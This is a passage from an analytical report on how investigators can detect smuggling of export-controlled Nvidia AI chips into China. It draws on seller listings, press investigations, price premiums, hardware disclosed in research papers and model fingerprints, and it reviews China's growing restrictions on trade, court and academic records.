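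Nvidia's figure of "a few dozen" also seems low. The PLA's requests for A100s and A800s would total over 200 chips even if each had been for only one, although an unknown share of the requests failed or came before the controls. Published notices don't show everything the military buys, because some conceal the buyer's name and secret projects may have no public notice. The records are too incomplete to support either Nvidia's figure or a much larger one.

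## Online listings and conversations with sellers

Private Chinese buyers don't have to publish tenders, but the resellers who supply them need customers, and selling the chips is legal in China. Many resellers therefore advertise on shopping sites and social media, or talk to people who visit their shops. An advertisement usually gives the product, price, city and contact details. Anyone can post one without having any chips, so an investigator has to find out whether the goods exist and when they entered the country.

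### From an advertisement to evidence

For *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) ran automated searches of Baidu Tieba, a forum where people also trade goods, and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They read each result and kept 132 listings that claimed to offer controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, because some were probably fake and the largest sales are unlikely to appear on such sites.

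If a Shenzhen trader advertises ten H100 servers at 2.5 million yuan ($350,000) each, an investigator can first search the web for the photographs, which may come from someone else's advertisement. A new photograph of a server beside a note with the day's date would be better evidence, but image generators can now produce one, so a live video call is safer. The investigator should also ask to see the packaging and the serial number, which the manufacturer can use to look up the first buyer. Grunewald and Fist list serial numbers, the exporter's identity and the identities of the people involved among the details that can lead directly to enforcement.

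A delivery receipt is better evidence than a signed contract, which doesn't show that the servers arrived. The most direct check is a test purchase, but a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and US rules forbid buying goods that the buyer knows were exported unlawfully. A cheaper option is to log in to the server remotely and run Nvidia's diagnostic software, which lists the model and serial number of each chip. This would show that the chips work, but not which country they are in.

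Grunewald and Fist warn that collecting evidence on the ground also risks retaliation from the Chinese security authorities, especially when Chinese citizens help.

### Four press investigations

Most of what outsiders know about the sellers comes from four investigations, by Reuters in June 2023, the Wall Street Journal in July 2024, the New York Times in August 2024 and the Financial Times in July 2025. Epoch AI summarises the last three.

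| Investigation | Sellers found | Sellers contacted | Largest trade described | Best support for the sellers' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | About 40 on one website | 10 | Small numbers of A100s | A buyer who had received four A100s |
| Wall Street Journal | More than 70 | 25 | Dozens of chips a month per seller | A student who carried chips |
| New York Times | Nearly 100 | 11 | More than 2,000 chips for $103 million | Photographs and a message to a supplier |
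| Financial Times | Several, not counted | Not given | Nearly $400 million by one distributor | Sales contracts and company filings |

The rising number of sellers is poor evidence of growth because the counts measured different things. Reuters took its figure from a single procurement website, the Journal counted distributors who advertised online, and the New York Times counted shops that claimed to sell the chips. The products sellers could offer are more informative. In 2023, only one of the ten vendors who spoke to Reuters could get H100s, which had been on the market since March. A year later, some of the Journal's sellers offered servers with eight high-end chips, and by 2025 the Financial Times was finding B200s.

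The Reuters reporters began at SEG Plaza, a Shenzhen skyscraper with ten floors of electronics shops. The shops didn't display the chips, but two vendors offered small numbers of A100s when asked, according to Inquirer's *Inside China’s underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). A Hong Kong start-up had a quote of about $19,150 per A100, close to the $20,000 that the Shenzhen vendors were asking, and a lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong said the department had bought four A100s from local vendors. Such buyers' accounts are more convincing than sellers' because the buyers have no stock to promote. Reuters could not estimate the total trade.

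A month later, *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban* (Lim, 2023) described reports of small quantities of both A100s and H100s on many Chinese shopping sites. More H100s may have been advertised at that point than were actually available.

Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) reports that the sellers the Journal found could usually deliver within weeks. It describes the quantities as too small for a technology giant but enough for a start-up or a small research institution. The Journal also found a student who had earned $600 for bringing six chips into China.

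A month later, the New York Times reported much bigger deals. One vendor told Swanson and Fu, in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another business owner described moving more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, and showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging the delivery with a supplier. The two newspapers probably found deals of such different sizes because they reached different sellers, since the trade can't have grown that much in a month.

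The Financial Times relied more on documents. It reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the H20 restriction of April 2025. Its sources were sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* adds that the newspaper also had reporters on the ground.

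These sources are more reliable than a stallholder's word, but the $1 billion figure is still an estimate. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) explains that it came from contracts the newspaper had reviewed, and that distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centres. The figure is therefore a more reliable measure of what people agreed to buy than of what arrived.

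Nvidia said that building data centres from smuggled products was inefficient. It doesn't support or repair such products, but independent workshops do. BNN Bloomberg's *In China repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that around a dozen small companies offered repairs, according to two of them, both in Shenzhen, that mainly fixed H100s. These companies may exaggerate how busy they are, but any H100 they repair must have reached China and been used.

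### Fake goods, repeated offers, boasts and old stock

A fraudulent seller may have no chips. Some importers showed off B300s well before the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. A few might have had early samples, but advertisements that early were more likely attempts to collect orders or deposits.

Other sellers deliver worse goods than they promised. Vendors warned Reuters in 2023 that people were passing off refurbished chips as A100s. GamersNexus, a hardware-review channel, interviewed middlemen, users and repairers for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) and found workshops salvaging parts from dead circuit boards and modifying them by hand. A working card may therefore have been rebuilt, which a photograph of the outside would be unlikely to show.

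New York Times reporter Ana Swanson said in Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024) that experts the newspaper consulted thought it would be very difficult to counterfeit such advanced products on that scale, though some might be refurbished older chips. This is a good argument against large numbers of fake chips, but some offers could still be fraudulent, since a swindler can post a photograph and collect payment without having any chips.

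Some B300s seem to have reached Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports one case, which Nvidia dismissed by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". This case and the Blackwell rack in the Shanghai loan documents make a B300 advertisement more believable than it would have been before the launch, but they don't verify any particular seller.

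Even honest brokers can inflate a count of chips for sale. If an importer has 200 H100s and five brokers each advertise them, the listings will add up to 1,000. Matching photographs, telephone numbers or unusual quantities can expose some of the duplicates, but many will remain because a broker can write a new advertisement for the same goods in minutes.

The listings Grunewald and Fist examined implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, a figure they call patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers who stated their stock averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Multiplying those averages by the 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 98,400, so they apparently assumed that sellers who gave no figure had as much stock as those who did, and that no two sellers were offering the same chips.

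Adding up contracts can also count the same chips twice. If an importer sells servers to a distributor for $90 million and the distributor sells them to a data centre for $100 million, two genuine contracts add up to $190 million for one set of machines. Counting only sales to final users would avoid this. Epoch AI also points out that some of the chips in the Financial Times investigation may be the same ones prosecutors later described in the Super Micro case, since Super Micro servers were popular with the sellers in the newspaper's investigation.

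Sellers have a reason to boast, because a customer with a large order wants a supplier who looks able to fill it. Most of the Journal's sellers took advance orders, so they didn't need much stock. Photographs and a message support the $103 million delivery, which is more evidence than most sellers offered, but both came from the business owner. The technology news site The Information interviewed eight smugglers as well as Nvidia employees and authorised distributors, and reviewed procurement documents, before reporting a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s.

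Messages that sellers did not expect outsiders to read are less likely to be sales talk. In the Thai case that Gerut describes, the alleged smugglers were discussing orders with each other. Both of their large orders still fell through, so sincere conversations may not lead to deliveries.

Old stock is the easiest problem to deal with if the advertisement names the chip, because an A100 could be left over from lawful imports but an H100 could not. The A100s that Reuters found in 2023 could have been old stock, although the vendors said they obtained chips from surplus stock of large US orders or through companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore. If the manufacturer could date an A100's serial number to 2023, that would rule out old stock for that chip.

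A server's brand can also hint at the smuggling route. Grunewald and Fist mention Chinese retailers advertising controlled chips in servers by Inspur and other Chinese makers, and infer that smugglers also bring in boards or cards for assembly in China. That is plausible, but Inspur's Californian relative Aivres builds servers outside China, so an investigator would want to know where a particular machine was assembled.

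### What a price difference means

A buyer in China will normally pay extra for a chip only if it is hard to get there. The premium, the percentage by which the Chinese price exceeds the price elsewhere, is therefore a rough measure of scarcity.

The estimated premium depends heavily on whether the seller's price is compared with the price of chips or of complete servers. The $103 million delivery consisted of complete servers, at up to $412,000 per eight-chip server, or $51,500 per chip. The server price is up to 37% more than the $300,000 that an H100 server typically cost. Epoch AI estimates that the chips originally cost about $50 million, or $25,000 each, and using that figure instead would make the premium over 100%. Tax, delivery time and the lack of a warranty also affect what a buyer will pay.

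| Date | Product | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 2 |
| July 2024 | Server with eight high-end chips | About $300,000 | About $300,000 | 1 |
| Around December 2025 | B300 server | About $560,000 | $570,000 to $680,000 | 0.8 to 1 |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over $1.1 million | $570,000 to $680,000 | At least 1.7 to 2 |
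| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | $570,000 to $680,000 | Up to 5 or 6 |

*美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026) reports the first B300 price, 4 million yuan, which Chinese traders told the Financial Times had more than doubled in six months. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the last price and puts the markup over US prices at five to six times. The price elsewhere is calculated from that markup and assumed to have been the same in the two earlier rows, so those ratios are approximate. The $3.4 million is the highest asking price, and a typical sale may have been much cheaper.

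Even so, B300s seem to have become much scarcer in China during 2026. The United States was cracking down on smuggling at the time, which would reduce supply, but demand was also strong. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese companies considered the black market because lawful H200s were stuck at the border. Prices alone don't show how much each cause contributed. Price changes can also distort dollar totals. If a crackdown halves the number of smuggled chips and doubles their price, the dollar value of the trade stays the same.

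A falling premium is just as ambiguous. It could mean that smugglers are bringing in more chips, but an analyst told Reuters in 2023 that premiums might collapse because start-ups left the market. Lawful supply can also lower premiums by reducing demand for smuggled chips. When the United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, demand for black-market chips appeared to weaken, according to Epoch AI. It is unclear whether demand recovered after China restricted the H20 itself. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator can ask sellers about delivery times and order sizes. More smuggling should bring faster deliveries and larger orders, whereas weak demand would leave sellers with unsold stock.

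Rental prices can point in the opposite direction from purchase prices. The Financial Times found that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Smuggling might have contributed to the low price, but so might the many A100s that were in China before the controls.

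### A surge of offers in November 2026

A sudden increase in chips for sale can have a cause other than smuggling. Sellers offered thousands of B300s in the days after the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Three people described the surge to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said a seller had given the new rule as its reason for selling. The other two said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

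The rule concerns remote access, so those data centres were presumably outside China, and the chips could have been there lawfully. Some Asian operators were trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers instead, and rental prices had dipped. An investigator who counted these offers as Chinese black-market supply would have mistaken a lawful sell-off for a surge in diversion.

The sell-off could still lead to diversion. That same week, reporter Joshua Yang found B300 servers for sale in China, and a Shenzhen vendor said that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips there. A smuggler who bought an unwanted server elsewhere in Asia for $600,000 might make more than $2 million by selling it in China, where asking prices reached $3.4 million. The serial numbers of the servers for sale that November would be worth keeping, because a match with a later advertisement in Shenzhen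 would show which ones had been diverted.

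## Research papers and model reports that name their hardware

Researchers usually name their chips because other scientists need to know the hardware to repeat an experiment and many conferences ask about it in a checklist, whereas resellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock. A paper in which a Chinese university group reports using eight H100s is therefore good evidence that the group had access to those chips, but it seldom shows where they were.

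### Where to look and how to count

Most hardware statements are a single sentence in the experiment section or an appendix. Code repositories can be more exact, because they sometimes contain logs in which Nvidia's diagnostic software has printed the chip's full model name. Such a log can show that an author wrote "A100" for an A800. Some model cards, the short documents developers publish to describe an AI model, also name the training chips. In the acknowledgements, authors may thank a computing centre or a foreign partner for machine time, which can be the only clue to where the chips are.

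An analyst collects all the papers from a conference or preprint site over a chosen period, keeps those with at least one Chinese affiliation, and extracts the names of the chips they mention. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted chip names from 13,921 papers published at three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They were studying citations, but their method also suits research on diversion.

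In one study, researchers split each paper into overlapping pieces and had a language model list only the hardware used in the paper's own work. They left out the introduction and the review of earlier work, where authors often mention other people's machines. They checked the results against 400 hand-labelled papers. About 92% of the chip names the model extracted were correct, and it found about 95% of those it should have. It did somewhat worse when the number of chips also had to match.

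Those error rates are good enough for studying trends but not for accusing anyone. If a search returned 200 Chinese papers that named the H100, about 16 might be mistakes, so the analyst would have to read the relevant passage in all 200.

The analyst then separates papers with only Chinese affiliations from those with foreign co-authors. The analyst also reads the footnotes, since a student at a Chinese university may have done the work during an internship in California. Grouping the papers by laboratory also helps, because ten papers may describe the same server. Among papers from 2025 that gave a chip count, 88% used eight or fewer.

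Journalists tried this method early. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI GPUs Ends Up In The Hands of Chinese Researchers*, The Telegraph found four papers, including work by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had used H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Despite U.S. sanctions, researchers in China can still access high-end Nvidia GPUs* notes that such papers often involved eight chips or fewer. Like university tenders, these papers are better evidence of who has a server than of the size of the trade.

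### Counts of AI models

Reports on large AI models can reveal much bigger clusters. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that only two of 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. They took the models from an Epoch AI database last updated in February 2025 and included only those with known training hardware. A model counted as notable if it was state of the art at its release, highly cited or historically significant.

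The result is good evidence that Chinese developers preferred foreign chips, but weak evidence of diversion, because many of those chips could have entered China lawfully. The sample also depends on disclosure, so a company that trained a model on smuggled chips and did not disclose them would not be among the 22.

In June 2026, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger count, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Their software searched each model card and any linked research paper or code repository for signs of particular chipmakers. It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%, and no sign of any chip for at least 40%.

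This sample covers developers worldwide, and the published results identify chipmakers but not specific chips, so they don't distinguish an H800 from an H100. Some of the evidence is also indirect. The software treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence that the developer used Nvidia chips, but a repository may mention CUDA only to help other people run the finished model. An investigator looking for diversion could use the team's published data as a list of documents to read, but not as a count of suspicious models.

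### When an H100 in a Chinese paper is lawful

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The group rented chips abroad | The name of a foreign cloud company or one of its server types | Chinese companies also rent out chips inside China |
| A foreign partner supplied the machines | A foreign co-author, or thanks to a foreign institution for machine time | The Chinese partner may have run the experiments at home |
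| An overseas office ran the experiments | The office's address beside the relevant authors | The purchase may have needed a licence even if the chips stayed abroad |
| The chip was an H800 | A log with the exact model name | The H800 may have arrived after October 2023 |

Cloud rental is the easiest explanation to overlook, because researchers may name only the chip. Chen and colleagues did not convert the names of cloud servers into chip models, which was sensible for measuring computing power. For someone tracing chips, though, "an Amazon p5 server" is more useful than "eight H100s", because it identifies a company that can be asked about the location. Time stamps in the logs cannot distinguish China from Malaysia or Singapore, which keep the same time.

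If a paper has a foreign co-author, the chips it names may have been used legally abroad, but the co-authorship doesn't prove this. If a Beijing laboratory publishes five papers using H100s, each with a different foreign partner, the laboratory is the most likely source of the chips. If all five have the same partner in Sydney, the machines may well be in Australia. The analyst can ask the authors, and an invoice from a foreign data centre would largely settle where the chips were used.

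The overseas-office explanation is legally the weakest. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials worried in June about a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies acquire the chips through foreign subsidiaries, which new guidance was meant to close. The Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that such purchases already needed a licence, so even if a company's Singapore office bought the H100s named in a paper, the purchase could still have been unlawful.

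A paper's date shows when researchers used an A100, not when someone imported it, so the chip may predate the 2022 controls.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek has described some of its hardware in unusual detail, and the dispute is mostly about what it left out. DeepSeek stated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which it could have bought lawfully in 2023.

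The statement is probably true. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's engineers said they "currently use" the H800 and explained how they designed the training around its slower links, which carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. They would have had much less reason to do this with H100s. A critic, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, also cited records showing that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

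But a training report describes the machines used to train one model, not everything its developer owns. Sherwood News reports that DeepSeek's co-founder Liang Wenfeng said the company had 10,000 A100s, about five times as many chips as in the V3 cluster. In September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gave a fuller account of the company's R1 model in Nature. A supplement disclosed that the researchers had used A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller model. CTV News describes this as the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's remark.

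The supplement also put R1's training at 80 hours on 512 H800s, or about 41,000 chip-hours. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the training cost as $294,000. That would be about $7 per chip-hour, five times the 10 yuan that a Chinese institution paid to rent H800s, so the cost almost certainly covers more work than those 80 hours. A single accurate sentence about hardware can therefore cover only a small part of a company's computing, though none of this is evidence of wrongdoing.

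The allegations concern other chips. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade the controls. Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says* quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek was also seeking remote access to data centres in the region. "Access" could therefore mean smuggled chips, rented ones or both. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

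DeepSeek's papers can't establish whether the company used H100s. It could have trained V3 and R1 on H800s, as it stated, while using H100s for other experiments or to answer customers' queries.

### The missing hardware statement for V4

The next dispute was about Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have never had a lawful route into China. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them. According to *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* (Alleyne, 2025), smugglers allegedly took dismantled equipment into China from sham data centres abroad.

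In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

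DeepSeek released the model, V4, that April. Its model card, DeepSeek (2026), covers the model's design, data and licence but not its training hardware. The longer technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), mentions testing one technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. This shows that the technique worked on both, but it doesn't establish which chips the company used to train the model.

Outside accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips but was still "stuck using old Hoppers", the generation that includes the H100 and H800. Ríos and colleagues cite reports of a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. The US official had said the chips were Blackwells.

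### Evidence in the models themselves

In November 2026, Will DePue published a way to check such claims without relying on the developer. A model's weights, the numbers it learns, begin as random values. How a chip generates those values depends partly on its number of processor cores, and faint traces of the values remain after training. For Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, DePue searched for the combination of chip and starting settings that would reproduce the traces in published weights.

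| Lab | Last model with a Hopper pattern | First model built on Blackwell | Estimated Blackwells used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

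The evidence for the chip generation is strong. The method agreed with the developer's statement for all 24 models that had one. The search covered trillions of combinations, so chance alone might produce a match of about 8 standard deviations, but the matches for the Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385. Specially configured AMD chips could in theory leave the same pattern, but DePue ruled them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the others.

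The pattern identifies only the chip that generated the starting values, and a developer could have moved to other chips afterwards. The estimated chip counts assume that no developer did. They are calculated from the size of each model and its training data, and their ranges are wide, such as 750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

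The method can't test the earlier H100 allegation, because H100s, H200s and H800s leave identical patterns. It also can't locate a chip. The best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells, more than a hundred times the 56 chips that C4ADS found in university contracts, but some or all of them could have been in data centres outside China. In DeepSeek's case, the claim that the chips were in China still depends on unnamed officials and press sources. Investigators would need a shipment record, a serial number or a look inside the Inner Mongolia site to confirm it.

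### Are authors disclosing less?

DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 but left them off the V4 model card. Unemployment Labs lists a similar change at Moonshot, which disclosed H800s for Kimi K2 and K2.5 but has no disclosure listed for K3. Both companies may have wanted to hide their hardware from Washington, or from a Chinese government that wants them to buy Chinese chips. But Ríos and colleagues point out that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also don't disclose which hardware they used for which model.

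In Chen and colleagues' sample, the share of papers naming a standard GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. These figures cover researchers from all countries, so the share could have fallen in China while rising overall. The team found that industry involvement and international collaboration made little difference to whether a paper named its chips, but they did not compare countries in this test.

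Secrecy about China's largest machines began before the chip controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study, traces it to the late 2010s and early 2020s, when announcing a Chinese supercomputer often led to US sanctions. The number of Chinese systems added to the study's database fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. The study concludes that secrecy had only a limited effect on its coverage.

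A better test would follow the same Chinese laboratories before and after each new control, and compare them with foreign laboratories publishing at the same conferences. It would count papers that name no chip separately from papers that name an older one. If Chinese papers stopped mentioning H100s but still mentioned A100s, the laboratories might have become selective about which chips they name, or they might have lost access to H100s. If the papers stopped naming any chips, secrecy would be the more likely reason.

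A single paper that names no GPU is weak evidence of concealment, because 43% of the 2025 conference papers named no standard GPU. Ten such papers in a row from one laboratory would have roughly a 1-in-5,000 chance of occurring if each paper were independent, but colleagues copy each other's habits, so the laboratory's own earlier papers are a fairer comparison. Successive versions of a single paper are more revealing, because a deleted chip name is hard to explain as habit. Revisions can also add hardware details, and the R1 paper disclosed the use of A100s only in its journal version.

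## China's limits on access to trade, company and procurement records

Chinese authorities have published less in recent years, and several databases and websites have blocked users abroad. Chinese laboratories can also leave a chip's name out of their papers. A fall in the number of tenders, court cases or theses that mention Nvidia may therefore be unrelated to how many chips reached China.

| Record | Limit on foreign readers | Since | What remains open |
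|---|---|---|---|
| Qichacha and Tianyancha (company data) | No ordinary access from abroad | 2022–23 | An approved overseas version of Qichacha |
| Wind (financial data) | No company-registration data | Spring 2023 | Most other data, at least in May 2023 |
| CNKI (academic work) | No theses, conference papers or statistical yearbooks | April 2023 | The rest of the database |
| Court judgments | Courts publish far fewer | 2021 | The top court's website, again reachable since late 2025 |
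| Government websites | About a tenth block foreign visitors; many more fail to load | Mostly 2022 | Nearly half of the sites |
| Military tenders | Many have gone offline | Unclear | Copies that researchers saved |
| Customs data | Detailed figures stopped for about a year | March 2018 | Totals by product and country |

### Company, financial and academic databases

Qichacha and Tianyancha are searchable databases of company registrations, shareholders and lawsuits, and tracing a Chinese supplier's owners is much slower without them. Both had been closed to users abroad for months by May 2023, according to Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). Qichacha accepts only Chinese phone numbers for registration, according to *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* by the Berlin think tank MERICS. Brussee's *Conceptualizing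 the reverse great firewall* (2026) quotes a notice from a third service, Aiqicha, that cites "relevant laws and regulations" in refusing access from outside the mainland.

Paying customers have had better access. Qichacha later announced an overseas version with Beijing's approval, starting with business users in Singapore and Hong Kong. The company told the South China Morning Post that it would offer the same types of data as its domestic version. A law firm may therefore get records that a student or a small newsroom can't.

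Wind, a Shanghai company whose terminals many investors use, closed its company-registration data to users abroad in spring 2023. More than ten users abroad told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still get Wind's other data and renew their subscriptions, although some think tanks and research firms reportedly could not. The Hong Kong branches of Chinese state-owned financial firms also lost some data. ThePrint reported that a Wind salesperson attributed the restrictions to the law on cross-border data transfers. This suggests that the restrictions depended at least partly on where the data went, not only on who read it.

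CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China. On 1 April 2023 it cut off foreign access to theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). The theses are probably the main loss for research on chip diversion, since an engineering student may describe the laboratory's server in detail. The leading international AI conferences publish their papers freely online, so most of the evidence in the previous section is unaffected.

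### Court, procurement and customs records

Court records from a lawsuit over undelivered servers can identify the seller, the buyer and the price. But Chinese courts published 63% fewer cases in 2022 than in 2020, according to MERICS. New civil cases, which include contract disputes, fell by 8% in 2021 and nearly 40% in 2022. There is no sign that the courts' workload fell. Prosecutors brought 12% more cases in 2022 than in 2017, though that figure covers only criminal cases and a longer period.

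The Supreme People's Court also blocked foreign visitors to its Chinese-language website, briefly in November 2022 and again from September 2023. China IP Law Update's *Forbidden* (2022), a blog post with later updates, reports that the site was open again on 24 December 2025. If an analyst finds more court cases in 2026 than in 2025, the restored access may be the reason.

Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, has produced the best measurement of website blocking. In November 2025, he tried to load all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from Shanghai and 13 places outside the mainland. About 91% loaded from Shanghai, two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and just under half from everywhere else. From the United States, 8.3% of the sites deliberately blocked the request and about 39% timed out. Brussee attributes most of the time-outs to poor network connections inside China.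 Some of those sites might also have blocked the request if it had reached them, so he estimates that up to 10.5% block foreigners.

An earlier MERICS test found blocking on only 3% of 517 popular government sites. Brussee's test included thousands of small local sites, so the difference between the two results isn't evidence that blocking tripled.

The blocking is uneven, which matters more to an investigator than the national average. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and so have many of its cities, including Hefei, where an institute sought H200s in 2025. Parts of the Xinjiang government also block them. Jiangxi province blocked foreigners from all its provincial sites in early 2025, then lifted most of the blocks. Brussee tested government sites but not those of universities or the armed forces, so his figures are only a rough guide to how many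 tenders foreigners can reach.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It reports that the requests are no longer accessible online but does not explain why. The military may have removed them for secrecy or because the tenders had expired. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* reported that authorities had restricted overseas access to databases, including those of procurement documents.

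Procurement records have continued to appear, however. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2025 military request for a server with H20 chips, and hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. C4ADS collected university contracts dated as late as mid-January 2026.

Chinese customs data has been interrupted before. According to the Asia Society, the customs administration stopped reporting figures for major commodities and countries in March 2018, and officials blamed technical problems. The United States and China were starting a trade war at the time, and Zhou and Yep (2018) wrote that the delay was feeding speculation about ulterior motives. Officials later promised to release the missing data in June 2019.

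Since 31 March 2019, the public has been able to apply to Chinese customs for more detailed statistics. These include the importer's place of registration, its type of ownership and the means of transport, according to LexisNexis China's *GAC* (2019). If the service still accepts foreign applicants, it could show whether, for example, private companies in Shenzhen import most of the servers that come from Malaysia. Through a Chinese partner, Panjiva once offered records that name individual companies, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *Panjiva partnership opens doors for global trade professionals*, but data sellers now list China among the countries that don't disclose them.

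Totals by product and partner country remain public, and Epoch AI's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese records used figures up to 2025.

### Why China restricts the records

Chinese officials mostly give security reasons for these limits. In 2022, the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", which means combining harmless facts to reveal a sensitive one. Chip investigators work in much the same way. The cyberspace regulator said CNKI held personal information and important data on telecoms, healthcare and scientific achievements, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. Some website operators cite cyberattacks. One site in Zhejiang province tells visitors from abroad that it has blocked them over a suspected attack, even on their first visit.

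MERICS attributes the limits partly to an effort to control what foreigners can say about China, and partly to more ordinary causes such as privacy rules and website updates. Brussee found no public order to block foreigners. He thinks local officials block all visitors from abroad because a leak can make them fail an inspection, while nobody checks whether their sites load abroad. He acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. He also notes that American government and military websites block users in China.

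Two laws provide much of the legal background. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts transfers of "important data" and forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. A Chinese reseller that sent its invoices to the US Commerce Department for an enforcement case could therefore break Chinese law. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, broadens the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to cover other documents and data related to "national security and interests", which it does not define. The main database closures came before July 2023, so the data rules are the likelier cause, although the South China Morning Post attributes the closures to both laws.

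In April 2026, the State Council issued regulations on supply-chain security that explicitly mention investigations. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, summarises Article 13 as an explicit ban on unauthorised information-gathering about supply chains. Its translation of the article is narrower, and says that authorities may act against anyone who gathers such information inside China in a way that breaks existing laws or rules. Article 13 might therefore cover paying someone in Shenzhen to photograph servers, but it does not obviously cover reading a Chinese tender in Washington.

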